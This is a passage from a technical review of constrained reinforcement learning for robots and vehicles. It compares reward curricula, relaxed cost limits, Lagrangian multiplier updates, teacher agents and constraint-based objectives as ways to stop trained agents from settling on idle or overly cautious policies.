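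Discounting reverses that comparison. At γ = 0.99, the value Pathare and colleagues used, the steady trip costs about €1.47 and parking costs about €1.38. The second stage gave no reward for arriving, so the curriculum created a bad optimum halfway through training, in which standing still was slightly better than even a perfect trip.

The third stage barely corrected this. After discounting, the payment for arriving is worth about €1.03, which makes the perfect trip about €0.94 better than parking. That gain is small compared with a possible €1,000 penalty, and the truck was already crawling by then. Its average speed fell further, to 3.0 m/s.

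In separate experiments without a curriculum, Pathare and colleagues multiplied the payment for arriving by 1, 10 or 36, and the truck arrived on 3.6%, 1% and 98.8% of trips, respectively. The truck trained with the largest payment also had lower operating costs than the one trained with the original payment (€3.58 against €6.88) and crashed or left the road less often. It would therefore probably have scored higher under the original payment too, which suggests that crawling was only a local optimum when the payment for arriving was present from the start.

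These results are limited evidence against learning the task first, because the truck's curriculum added the main task reward last, the opposite of what Freitag and colleagues did. The truck could learn something about arriving in the first stage only because arriving early saved wages. But the experiment shows that adding reward terms in stages does not help by itself, and that each stage needs its own check for a bad optimum. Dividing the costs by distance made crawling expensive, and after that change the curriculum made no difference.

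### Relaxing a limit during training

A threshold can cause the same problem as a penalty. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) uses a small grid world in which an agent must cross a cold river to reach its goal. The agent can spend at most five steps in the water, and the shortest crossing takes exactly five.

Two standard algorithms for constrained problems, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, both learned to stay at the starting point. CPO is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update, while PPO-Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. Staying at the start was a local optimum, since crossing was allowed and would have yielded more reward.

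Their remedy starts with a loose limit and tightens it during training. They compare this to rescue workers who practise in warm water, where they can stay for 15 minutes, before working in cold water, where they have three. In the simplest schedule, the limit falls in a straight line:

d = p·d_final + (1 − p)·d_start

Here p is the fraction of training completed, so the rescue workers' limit would be nine minutes at the halfway point. With schedules like this, both algorithms learned to cross the river.

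In a second grid world, the method backfired. The strict limit allowed the agent only one step in the water, but there was also a dry route around it. Both algorithms found the dry route when they trained with the strict limit from the start. When the limit started loose and tightened on a fixed schedule, they settled into a local optimum that went through the water. They were still taking that route when the limit became strict, and so violated it.

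Shperberg and colleagues reduced this risk by tightening the limit only when the agent was stable and within the current limit. Their program compares the average reward and cost in two successive blocks of episodes, and leaves the limit unchanged if either has changed by more than 10%. If both are stable and the agent is within the limit, the program lowers the limit to slightly below the agent's recent average cost. If both are stable but the agent is over the limit, the program adds noise to the agent's actions so that it tries something else. With this version, both algorithms found the dry route.

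They also tested the method on three Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated car had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The limit was loose for the first 95% of ten million steps and strict for the rest. The adaptive version raised the return by 40% to 900% for PPO-Lagrangian and by 15% to 80% for CPO, compared with training under the strict limit throughout. Since some gains were as large as 900%, the ordinary algorithm had probably earned very little on some tasks.

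PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit with or without the relaxed training. CPO finished above the limit in both cases, so relaxing the limit neither caused nor fixed the violation.

### Safety first

Relaxed training deliberately allows violations that the final policy must avoid. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the cost limit fixed and changes the task. Its curriculum starts with goals that the agent can reach at low cost, such as large targets away from any hazard. Once the agent is reliably safe on those, the curriculum favours goals where the agent earns a high reward. Finally, it moves towards the goals the designer cares about, choosing only those where the agent's expected cost is low and its expected reward is high.

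They measured safety during training by adding up the excess cost in every episode:

total violation = Σ max(0, expected cost − limit)

An episode below the limit counts as zero, so a very cautious episode cannot cancel out a dangerous one.

The tests used a maze and two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. Every method used PPO-Lagrangian to update the policy. The safety-first curriculum ended with zero cost and the highest median success rate on all three tasks. Among the methods that did equally well on a task, it also had the fewest violations during training.

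Some methods had fewer violations but didn't learn the task reliably. In the maze, agents trained on the final goals from the start had the fewest violations but often failed to reach those goals. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that such agents may be too conservative.

They removed parts of the curriculum on the box-pushing task to see which ones mattered. Without the initial safety stage, several runs ended with policies that still incurred costs. Removing both the safety stage and the high-reward stage led to the most violations during training and lowered the final success rate. Removing only the high-reward stage kept violations low but slowed learning.

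The choice between the two approaches depends on the immediate harm a violation does. Loosening a limit or postponing a penalty is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash or a surge of energy use wastes only computing time, or in a physical training area where mistakes are harmless. Shperberg and colleagues say that strict limits remain necessary where safety is critical. A car learning among pedestrians is a clear case. Jerk on a real robot arm may be another, if a few violent movements can damage its gears.

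For a real robot, a designer can finish the risky part of training in simulation, as Hwangbo and colleagues did. If the robot has to learn on the hardware, starting with easier tasks is safer than starting with looser limits, but it does not rule out violations. Koprulu and colleagues' method does not guarantee a limit on total violations during training, and may need several rounds to find safe goals if the first ones it tries are dangerous.

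## Letting training set the weights

A reward curriculum raises a penalty's weight on a schedule, or once the agent has stopped improving at the task. Lagrangian methods instead adjust the weight by comparing the measured cost with a limit the designer sets.

### From a limit to a weight

For a constrained Markov decision process with expected reward J_R, expected cost J_C and limit d, the Lagrangian combines the reward and the limit in one expression:

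L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ cannot be negative. Training searches for the policy that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes it. If a policy's cost exceeds d, raising λ lowers L without limit. If the cost is below d, raising λ increases L, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The policy with the highest L under its worst-case λ is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

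In practice the program changes λ in small steps. L changes with λ at a rate of −(J_C − d), so the step that lowers L is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d))

Here η is the step size. Between these updates, the agent trains on the reward r − λc, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. It is therefore learning from an ordinary penalty, and λ has a break-even value just like a weight set by hand.

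Unlike a fixed weight, a learned weight λ falls once the agent complies. As *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, a lower λ lets training concentrate on the main reward again. If λ reaches zero, further caution earns nothing and an idle agent can try moving without a penalty, which removes part of the incentive to idle.

How quickly it does so depends on the update. Suppose d is 25, η is 0.02 and λ starts at zero. If the measured costs are 100, 80, 50, 10 and 5, then λ becomes 1.5, 2.6, 3.1, 2.8 and 2.4. The agent is well within the limit by the fourth update, but λ is still higher than after the first.

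Suppose the agent could now adopt a policy that earns 40 on the task at a cost of 20. The limit of 25 permits this policy, but at λ = 2.4 it scores 40 − 48 = −8, while the idle policy scores zero. If the agent responds by standing still, λ falls by only 0.5 per update, because a cost of zero is only 25 below the limit, whereas a cost of 100 had raised λ by 1.5 in one update. After one idle update, λ is 1.9 and the useful policy scores 2, but by then the agent may be stuck in a local optimum. Shperberg and colleagues' river-crossing agent stayed at its starting point under this method, although the limit allowed it to cross.

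Even a perfect learner can keep returning to the idle policy. In the earlier example of three policies, idle scored best when the penalty weight λ was above 2, fast scored best below 2, and careful never scored best. With a cost limit of 0.3, the fast policy's cost of 0.5 raises λ until idle scores best, and the idle policy's cost of zero then lowers λ until fast scores best again. The learner spends about 60% of updates on fast and 40% on idle, so its average cost equals the limit. If training stops during an idle period, the trained robot does nothing.

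When there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that a fixed weighted sum can let some constraints overshadow others. Separate multipliers help because the weight on a neglected limit keeps rising, but they can also overcorrect when several rise at once. If an untrained arm breaks its limits on effort, jerk and abrupt commands together, the three rising multipliers push it towards stillness.

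### Two early algorithms

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), or RCPO, trains the policy and the multiplier at different speeds. The policy learns quickly under the current λ, while λ rises slowly until the agent meets the constraint. The slow updates give the policy time to respond, so λ doesn't keep growing because of violations that the agent is already correcting. For the same reason, λ comes down slowly if it has risen too far.

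Constrained policy optimisation (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) computes a new multiplier for each policy update instead of carrying one over. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) describes the steps. The algorithm estimates how small changes in the policy would affect the reward and the cost, and limits how different the new policy may be. Within that limit, it chooses the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the constraint. If no allowed change can meet the constraint, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. Finally, it shortens the step if new estimates show that the cost would still be too high. The cost-only step makes sense for a car that is about to crash, but when the cost is a clumsy arm's effort, the fastest way to reduce it is probably to move less.

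A threshold also works badly if the reward still includes a large penalty for the same harm. Van Havermaet and colleagues show this with a grid in which an agent loses 1 per step and has three routes to its goal. They wanted the agent to take the middle route, but the limit permitted all three, and which one scored best depended on the penalty for ending in an unsafe state.

| Penalty for an unsafe ending | Risky short route | Middle route | Long safe route |
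|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.8 | −8 |
| −10 | −11.75 | −4.8 | −8 |
| −100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | −8 |

With a penalty of −100, the agent takes the long detour, even though the middle route meets the limit. With no penalty, it takes the risky route, because ending early means losing less reward to further steps. These scores imply that the risky route ends badly about 88% of the time, which is within the example's very loose limit of 90%. The proposed remedy removes the unsafe-state signal from the reward calculation and leaves safety to the constraint.

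### Correcting a slow multiplier

The plain update adds up every past excess over the limit, so old violations continue to count after the agent has corrected them. Control engineers call this integral control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, compare it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which Stooke and colleagues had applied to the multiplier in 2020. If g is the current excess J_C − d, the PID rule is:

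λ = max(0, K_p·g + K_i·(sum of past and present g) + K_d·(rate of change of g))

The proportional term depends only on the current cost, so it raises λ as soon as the agent breaks the limit and lowers it as soon as the agent complies. The derivative term responds to the trend in the cost, so λ can start rising while the cost is still climbing towards the limit and start falling while the cost is still coming down. The three gains K_p, K_i and K_d also need tuning.

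The following table applies several rules to the same costs as before. The proportional column uses K_p = 0.05 and K_i = 0.02, with no derivative term. The last column shows SDLA, a method explained below. In real training, a different λ would also change the later costs, so the table compares only how the rules react.

| Measured cost | Plain update | With proportional term | SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|
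| 100 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 10 |
| 80 | 2.6 | 5.35 | 10 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 4.35 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.40 | 0 |

The proportional term makes λ much higher during the violation and lower afterwards. A derivative gain of 0.02 would lower λ by another 0.8 when the cost drops from 50 to 10. However, the high early values could themselves cause an untrained agent to idle, so a quicker response is not necessarily safer for the task.

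In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a controller based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The first of its two changes is a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. With a steady starting cost of 100, a limit of 25 and a speed setting of 0.1 per update, the target is about 80 after 10 updates and 28 after 50. The moving target resembles the relaxed limits that Shperberg and colleagues used, and it reduces the early pressure to stop moving.

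The second change adds an observer, a small calculation that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from anything other than λ, such as noise or the policy's own learning. The controller then adjusts λ to cancel that effect. Zhang and colleagues show that the plain update and PID are both special cases of their rule.

One experiment compared the three rules using PPO on RacecarGoal, a simulated driving task. The share of training spent over the limit was 80.87% with the plain update, 72.30% with PID and 47.08% with ADRC. Average cost was 54.24, 49.02 and 30.12, respectively. These figures measure only safety during training, so an agent that stayed parked would also do well on them.

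They report both cost and return for policies trained on Swimmer, where a simulated body swims under a speed limit. With PPO, replacing PID with ADRC cut the average cost from 22.44 to 16.77 and barely changed the return, which went from 30.10 to 29.39. With TRPO, an older algorithm that also restricts the size of each policy change, cost fell from 21.34 to 19.03 and return rose from 28.72 to 36.32. The lower costs therefore didn't come from policies that stopped swimming.

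ADRC still needed tuning. Changing one control gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate on RacecarGoal from 20.43% to 69.98%, although even the worst setting had a lower rate than PID's 79.25%.

Structural dual adaptation (SDLA), from November 2026, discards the accumulated history. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate λ afresh from each batch of recent episodes. The method takes the batch's average cost, c, and a second average, m, which gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after penalties. Between zero and a maximum value, λ satisfies:

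λ = β·(c + m − d)

The value of m depends on λ, so the program searches for a λ that makes both sides of the rule equal. The constant β controls how strongly λ responds. Yu and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a maximum of 10. If every episode in a batch has the same cost, c and m are equal and the rule becomes λ = 0.1·(2c − d), which gives the values in the table.

SDLA drops the penalty as soon as the cost is low enough, so it doesn't penalize an agent for old violations. But it starts penalizing before the cost reaches the limit. In the simple case with a limit of 25, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5, and λ is already 1.5 at a cost of 20. This restores some of the incentive for excess caution that a threshold is supposed to remove.

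Yu and colleagues tested SDLA on HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, in which agents see through a first-person camera. SDLA was the only method to meet the cost limit in all 18 settings, and in each it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. The table shows two of the hardest settings, both with a limit of 5.

| Method | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Detonator's Dilemma: reward | Detonator's Dilemma: cost |
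|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 53.16 | 68.27 | 49.36 | 23.72 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 0.01 | 0.02 | 49.95 | 19.79 |
| PPO, plain update | 8.02 | 9.74 | 19.27 | 5.26 |
| PPO, PID | 13.51 | 5.14 | 20.49 | 4.87 |
| PPO, SDLA | 26.21 | 4.48 | 20.82 | 3.87 |

The fixed penalty was far too heavy for Remedy Rush, where the agent did almost nothing, and too light for Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent's cost was about four times the limit. All three adaptive methods avoided both extremes. This is some of the clearest evidence that setting the weight automatically can prevent the idling that a badly chosen fixed weight causes.

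SDLA's early penalty may still have made it too cautious in places. On the hardest version of another task, Armament Burden, it earned 2.87 at a cost of 2.85, with a limit of 50. Human players averaged 9.00 at a cost of 31.40, so more reward was available within the limit. The other algorithms, except for the almost idle fixed-penalty agent, incurred higher costs than SDLA and earned between 1.99 and 2.78, so the task itself seems hard to learn.

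In simulated locomotion tasks with speed limits, SDLA kept costs low with little loss of return. Its four-legged Ant earned a return of 3,200 at a cost of 19.73, compared with 3,206 at 22.46 for the plain update. The Ant exceeded its cost limit of 25 in 6.7% of training updates with SDLA and 38.7% with the plain update. On Swimmer, SDLA's average return was 116, compared with 65 for the plain update, but SDLA's standard deviation across five runs was 58.

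Two other methods try to make the response less erratic. *CSPO* (2026) adds a penalty proportional to the excess, which disappears when the agent meets the limit, so that λ can change more gradually. *SGPC* (2026) guides policy updates towards actions it predicts to be safe, and reports smaller swings in cost near the limit than Lagrangian methods. On a speed-limited walking task, its return rose quickly after the cost had settled below the limit, as a designer would hope once caution stops being useful.

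### Agents that stay safe and achieve little

Lagging multipliers are known to overshoot in both directions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cycle in which the penalty is first too weak, so the agent breaks the limit, and then too strong, so the agent becomes overly conservative. They say that PID often does no better than the plain update in practice. In their tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, PID reduced the swings but often lowered return.

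The button-pressing tasks were the hardest. SAC with PID and two other methods became so cautious that performance suffered, while SAC with the plain update and two others far exceeded the limit. One of the overcautious methods used a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Raising the penalty near a hazard can also raise it in safe places nearby, because a network generalises from one state to similar ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues train the network towards a calculated target value for each state, and add a penalty that responds immediately to violations. Their version kept violations low on the button tasks and still learned to press the buttons.

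A low return under a cost limit doesn't always mean that the agent idled. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost limit of 20 to six tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 23.50 on a goal-reaching task at a cost of 20.70, but only 1.81 on box pushing at a cost of 19.82 and 2.62 on button pressing at a cost of 18.50. It met the limit on the last two tasks but used nearly all of the permitted cost, so it must have been moving among the hazards. Another method had a return of −2.73 on button pressing at a cost of just 3.37, which looks more like avoidance.

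In these tasks, a robot that stays still gets a return of about zero. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tested a baseline that cut cost by 88% compared with unconstrained SAC but had a return of −14.12. Because that return is well below zero, the robot probably moved away from its goal.

A low violation rate can be just as misleading. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested three methods in DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. One of them, CDT, is a policy that takes a desired return and the remaining cost budget as inputs. It never learned to find the goal and had a final return of 0.010. Yet it exceeded its budget in only 10.8% of episodes, the lowest rate of the three, so a ranking by violations alone would put it first.

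Kwon and colleagues' own method uses the plain multiplier update after training has finished. Between test episodes, it raises λ if the last episode went over budget, which makes the policy less likely to choose actions with a high predicted cost. To keep the policy from neglecting the task, they cap λ in advance at the largest fixed value, of a range tried on training tasks, that kept the average return above 75% of its level at λ = 0. In three of the five test environments, the method had lower costs than a similar policy without it, but its return was 5% to 7% lower. A designer could use a similar cap during training, though choosing it requires a policy that already does the task.

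### When the limit is too tight

If every policy's expected cost exceeds d, J_C − d is always positive and λ keeps rising. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that when the multiplier depends on the state, the update drives it to infinity in states where no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the lowest possible cost is 30 and the limit is 25. With η = 0.02, λ rises by at least 0.1 at every update and reaches 100 within a thousand updates.

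Zhang and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the policy updates to a reasonable size without changing which policy is best. At λ = 100, the task reward has a weight of about 1% and the cost about 99%. The agent learns to minimise cost and neglects everything else, but it still breaks the limit.

A multiplier that keeps rising without levelling off is therefore a useful sign that no good policy exists. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) presents a planning method for self-driving cars that uses the multiplier to classify individual states. A value of zero means the state is safe, a finite positive value means it is on the boundary, and a value above a preset maximum is treated as infinite and means the state is unsafe. During training, a rising multiplier is not conclusive, because it also keeps rising when a good policy exists but the agent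 hasn't found it.

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the designer more information when no policy meets the constraints, though its method requires a known model of the environment. In that case, the method's running values drift in a fixed direction, which indicates how to relax the limits to make the problem solvable. The method also returns a policy that comes as close as possible to meeting the constraints.

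With effort penalties, a different case is probably more common, in which the designer sets the limit too low for any useful policy to meet. An arm that does nothing uses no effort, so the constrained problem still has a solution, but that solution is an arm that barely moves. The multiplier may level off or return to zero, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. Because the limit itself makes idling optimal, a better controller for λ can't fix the problem. The designer can check for it by measuring the effort of a policy trained on the task alone, then seeing how far further training can reduce that effort before task performance drops.

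### Limits on energy and smoothness

Freitag and colleagues object that any threshold for energy use or smoothness is arbitrary. A limit of 100 watts does not reward a robot for using only 70, even if it could do so with almost no loss in task performance.

The usual reply is that a limit in physical units is easier to choose than a weight. If a delivery robot has a 500 watt-hour battery and must work for five hours, the designer knows before any training that it can use at most 100 watts on average. These facts don't determine the weight, because the weight that leads to 100 watts also depends on the scale of the task reward and on the other policies available to the robot. If the designer doubles the task reward, the weight has to double too, while the limit stays the same. Van Havermaet and colleagues likewise argue that even experts find it hard to choose a weight for safety, because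 its relation to the resulting level of safety is far from straightforward.

The reply is strong for energy, where a battery or a motor's heat rating sets the limit, but weaker for smoothness. A gearbox may have a maximum safe acceleration, but a limit on average jerk does not rule out a single violent movement. Where no rating exists, the designer could measure the jerk of an existing controller that moves acceptably and use that as the limit. Such a limit is still easier to judge than a weight, since anyone can watch the controller and decide whether its motion is smooth enough.

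A limit must also suit the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* made this point by using the single limit of 20 across tasks, which left the returns for pushing and button pressing too low to tell the methods apart. Its main experiments set a different limit for each task according to its difficulty. Setting limits this way requires trial runs to find out what is achievable on each task, just as setting weights does.

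Designers can mix approaches. They could limit energy use to protect the battery and add a fixed penalty to discourage waste below that limit. The penalty needs a weight, but it can be small because the limit is the main control on energy use. Designers could also require a minimum level of task success and minimise energy use subject to that requirement.

### A teacher that adjusts the weights

Instead of asking for a limit, a second learning agent can choose the weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, call this agent the teacher and the robot's policy the student. The student's reward is the task term plus several auxiliary terms, each with a weight between 0 and 1:

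r = r_task + w₁·r_aux,1 + w₂·r_aux,2 + …

The teacher takes as input the recent history of the weights it chose, the student's task reward and the student's score on each auxiliary term. It outputs a new set of weights, which the student trains with for a while. The teacher's reward is the task reward the student then earns. The teacher and student both learn with PPO.

The teacher's reward doesn't depend on keeping penalties low. If a heavy collision penalty made the student stand still, the teacher would get no reward, and it could do better by lowering the penalty's weight. A Lagrangian method responds only to the constraint cost, so a robot that stands still counts as a success. But the teacher can also reduce the weight on something the designer cares about, such as stability, without limit if that helps the student reach its goal.

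Wang and colleagues compared the teacher with weights set by experts and with weights that changed at random. The two tasks were driving through narrow corridors without a collision and driving a small vehicle over steep, rough ground.

| Test | Expert weights | Random weights | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, simulated: success | 80.32% | 76.15% | 82.67% |
| Rough ground, simulated: success | 34.44% | 12.22% | 76.67% |
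| Rough ground, simulated: average pitch | 5.33° | 5.12° | 6.06° |
| Rough ground, real vehicle: success | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rough ground, real vehicle: average roll | 9.12° | 7.82° | 4.80° |

The advantage is large on rough ground but small in the corridors, where it is not much more than the standard deviation of either result. In simulation, the vehicle tilted forwards and backwards slightly more with the teacher, as one might expect from a teacher rewarded only for the task. The real vehicle was steadier and more successful with the teacher, but five trials per method are too few to measure the real-world difference well.

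During training on rough ground, the teacher raised the weight on the tilt penalty from 0.47 to 0.55, then lowered it to 0.42. The weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and the weights on speed and the stalling penalty rose from just over 0.5 to 0.65. Freitag and colleagues' curriculum, by contrast, starts without penalties.

These changes are modest, and random changes did worse than fixed weights, so it is unclear whether the vehicle benefited from weights that changed at the right time or from weights that were better than the experts' throughout. Training a new student with the teacher's average weights held fixed would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

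The experiments also provide little direct evidence about idle policies. On rough ground, the reward already penalized stalling. Wang and colleagues don't report that the expert-weighted vehicle failed by standing still, and it may have rolled over or gotten stuck instead. If a student has never succeeded and its task reward is zero under every set of weights the teacher has tried, the teacher has no evidence that any set is better than the rest.

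## Rewriting the objective so that neglect does not pay

Lagrangian methods and teacher agents adjust a penalty's weight during training, but an idle policy still scores about zero, and an early attempt at the task can score lower. Researchers have also tried changing the objective itself, so that a policy that neglects the task breaks a requirement or misses most of the reward. An idle policy can often still earn some reward under the new objective, and how well the change works depends on how much.

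### Making task success a constraint

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy and colleagues trained simulated video-game characters to reach a goal while following rules about how they moved. The rules were to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried enforcing the rules with fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each penalty in every combination. With only the marker rule, every weight produced a character that followed it, and many of those characters also did well at the task. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that followed both and did well at the task. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

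They then replaced the penalties with constraints. The cost for each rule is 1 on any step where the character breaks it and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of steps that break the rule. A designer can therefore limit contact with lava to at most 1% of steps without first running trials to learn what costs are typical.

Each rule has its own multiplier, which can become enormous if the agent takes a long time to learn the rule. To show this, Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's performance collapsed. They prevented this by making the weights share a fixed total:

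λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The number z_k rises while the agent breaks rule k and falls while it complies, and a₀ is a constant. The task reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K).

The weight left for the task reward can be very small. With five rules and a₀ at 0, it is 1.6% if z has reached 3 for three of the rules and is 0 for the other two. In Roy and colleagues' experiment with five rules, the character learned to follow all of them and failed the task entirely. They call this a trivial behaviour that is very hard to leave without breaking a rule, but they don't say whether the character stood still.

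Their remedy was to add a constraint requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. An idle character never reaches the goal, so it breaks this constraint in every episode, however well it follows the other rules. The constraint's weight keeps rising until the character tries something else. In the example, if this constraint's z also reaches 3, its weight is 24%.

A success constraint alone gives no guidance to a character that has never succeeded, because all failures count the same. The ordinary task reward also increases with progress towards the goal, so Roy and colleagues set its weight to the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's weight. They call this a bootstrap constraint. In the example, it raises the task reward's weight from about 1% to 24%.

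With the plain success constraint, the characters learned to follow all five rules and reach the goal. They improved at the task much faster with the bootstrap version. These results are averages over five runs of ten million steps each. In a larger game world with uneven terrain, buildings and jump pads, a character trained with the bootstrap constraint learned the task and four rules in up to 50 million steps.

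The required success rate has to be achievable. If no policy can follow the rules and still succeed 99% of the time, the success constraint's weight keeps growing, the rules count for less, and the character will probably start to break them. That may be acceptable in a game but not for a robot working near people. A lower required rate would still make idling a violation.

### A task made only of constraints

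Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their agent maximises

λ₁·J₁(π) + λ₂·J₂(π) + … + λ_M·J_M(π)

where each λ is a Lagrange multiplier and J_m is the expected total of a function that is negative when the agent misses requirement m.

They used this to teach Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up. At the last time step, every hip joint had to be within 0.001 radians of its target angle and every knee within 0.001 metres of its target position. The other constraints required the robot not to fall, not to touch the floor with its body, not to swing its legs faster than 2 radians per second, and to finish level.

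An idle robot can satisfy several of these constraints, but not the one on its final pose. If a knee starts 0.2 metres from its target and never moves, its score at the end of the episode is 0.001 − 0.2 = −0.199. The multiplier on that score keeps rising while the robot stays down.

Ishihara and colleagues also tried five hand-written rewards, and in simulation none of them got the robot fully upright. One deducted 0.001 per step for each unit of distance from the upright pose, and 1 for a fall. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays one unit away loses at most 0.1 in total. Trying to stand is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of falling is below roughly 10%, which seems unlikely for an untrained robot. Ishihara and colleagues don't say whether this robot stayed still, and they don't claim that every possible reward would have failed.

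The policy trained with all the constraints got the real robot upright from each of the 19 starting poses tested. Each constraint also had its intended effect. In simulation, for example, adding the limit on leg swing reduced the highest joint speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second and made the final pose only slightly less accurate.

SAC-Lagrangian learned the task, but PPO-Lagrangian did not. A separate pendulum test gave the same result when the constraint applied only at the last step. The approach suits only tasks that a designer can describe with limits. Walking as fast as possible has no natural limit, so Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward for such tasks.

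### Putting future reward at risk

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, made the cost of a violation depend on how much reward the agent stands to lose. The name is short for Constraints as Terminations. Each violation carries a probability δ of ending all reward from that step on, so the agent maximises the expected value of

γ(1 − δ₀)·r₀ + γ²(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)·r₁ + …

The worst current violation determines δ:

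δ = largest value over all constraints i of p_i × min(1, violation_i / scale_i)

Here p_i is the highest probability that constraint i can produce, and scale_i is a running average of the largest violations in recent training batches. A violation changes only the reward calculation, so the simulated robot keeps moving and has a chance to learn how to recover.

Suppose an idle robot breaks no limits and earns nothing, while a clumsy walker earns 1 per step but breaks a limit on every step, with δ = 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the clumsy walker's discounted total is 8.2, compared with 99 for a walker that breaks no limits. The clumsy walker loses 92% of its reward but still scores higher than the idle robot. With an ordinary penalty of 2 per step, its net reward would be −1 per step, and the idle robot would score higher.

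The advantage disappears if δ is 1, because the clumsy walker then scores zero as well. An untrained robot breaks some limit almost constantly, so it gets no reward to learn from. In simulation on flat ground, Chane-Sane and colleagues found that two overly strict versions failed to learn and scored 0. One ended all reward at any violation, and the other set p to 1 for every limit. The successful version reserved p = 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces, and raised p for the other limits from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Its average reward was 683, and it exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A competing constrained algorithm, N-P3O, scored 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

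They then tested two versions on a real four-legged robot, Solo-12. One rewarded the robot for matching the commanded speed, and the other treated a speed error above 0.2 m/s as a violation. Each success rate comes from 40 attempts.

| Test | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 85% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% |
| High platform | 77.5% | 85% |
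| Average time over torque limit | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The robot trained with a speed reward often would not cross the stairs sideways. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the other version explored unsafe behaviour more readily, which would also explain its higher torque.

The reward a robot could earn by standing still may have contributed. Under the speed reward exp(−e²/σ²) described earlier, with σ = 0.5 m/s and a commanded speed of 0.3 m/s, a stationary robot earns 70% of the maximum without risking a violation. When speed is a constraint, the same robot's 0.3 m/s error exceeds the 0.2 m/s tolerance, so it risks losing reward.

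CaT also assumes that rewards are never negative. A designer can always satisfy this by adding a constant to the reward, but the constant acts like a survival bonus. If the designer adds 2 per step in the example above, the idle robot's total becomes 198 and the clumsy walker's only about 25.

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out that leaving negative rewards in place causes the opposite problem. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 on the task and loses 1.0 in energy penalties, for a total of −0.8. A violation with δ = 0.25 shrinks that loss to −0.6 and shrinks every later loss too, so the robot can reduce its losses by breaking a limit.

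They replaced the energy penalty with a reward of exp(−power/μ), where μ is a constant, and treated smoothness similarly. Neither term can be negative, but a robot that doesn't move earns both in full. Their simulated lunar robot, a quadruped with an arm, learned its task anyway and brought its gripper to within 3.2 cm and 6.8 degrees of the target pose on average. They also raised p gradually to keep training from settling early on an overly cautious policy.

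*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026), a related project, gives enough detail to calculate the reward for idling. In it, a simulated spacecraft uses two arms to catch tumbling debris and stop it rotating. A spacecraft that hovers 0.95 metres from the debris without moving its arms earns 5 for keeping them still, 7 for smooth commands and about 0.1 for being near the debris. A steady grip on debris that has stopped moving earns close to 50.

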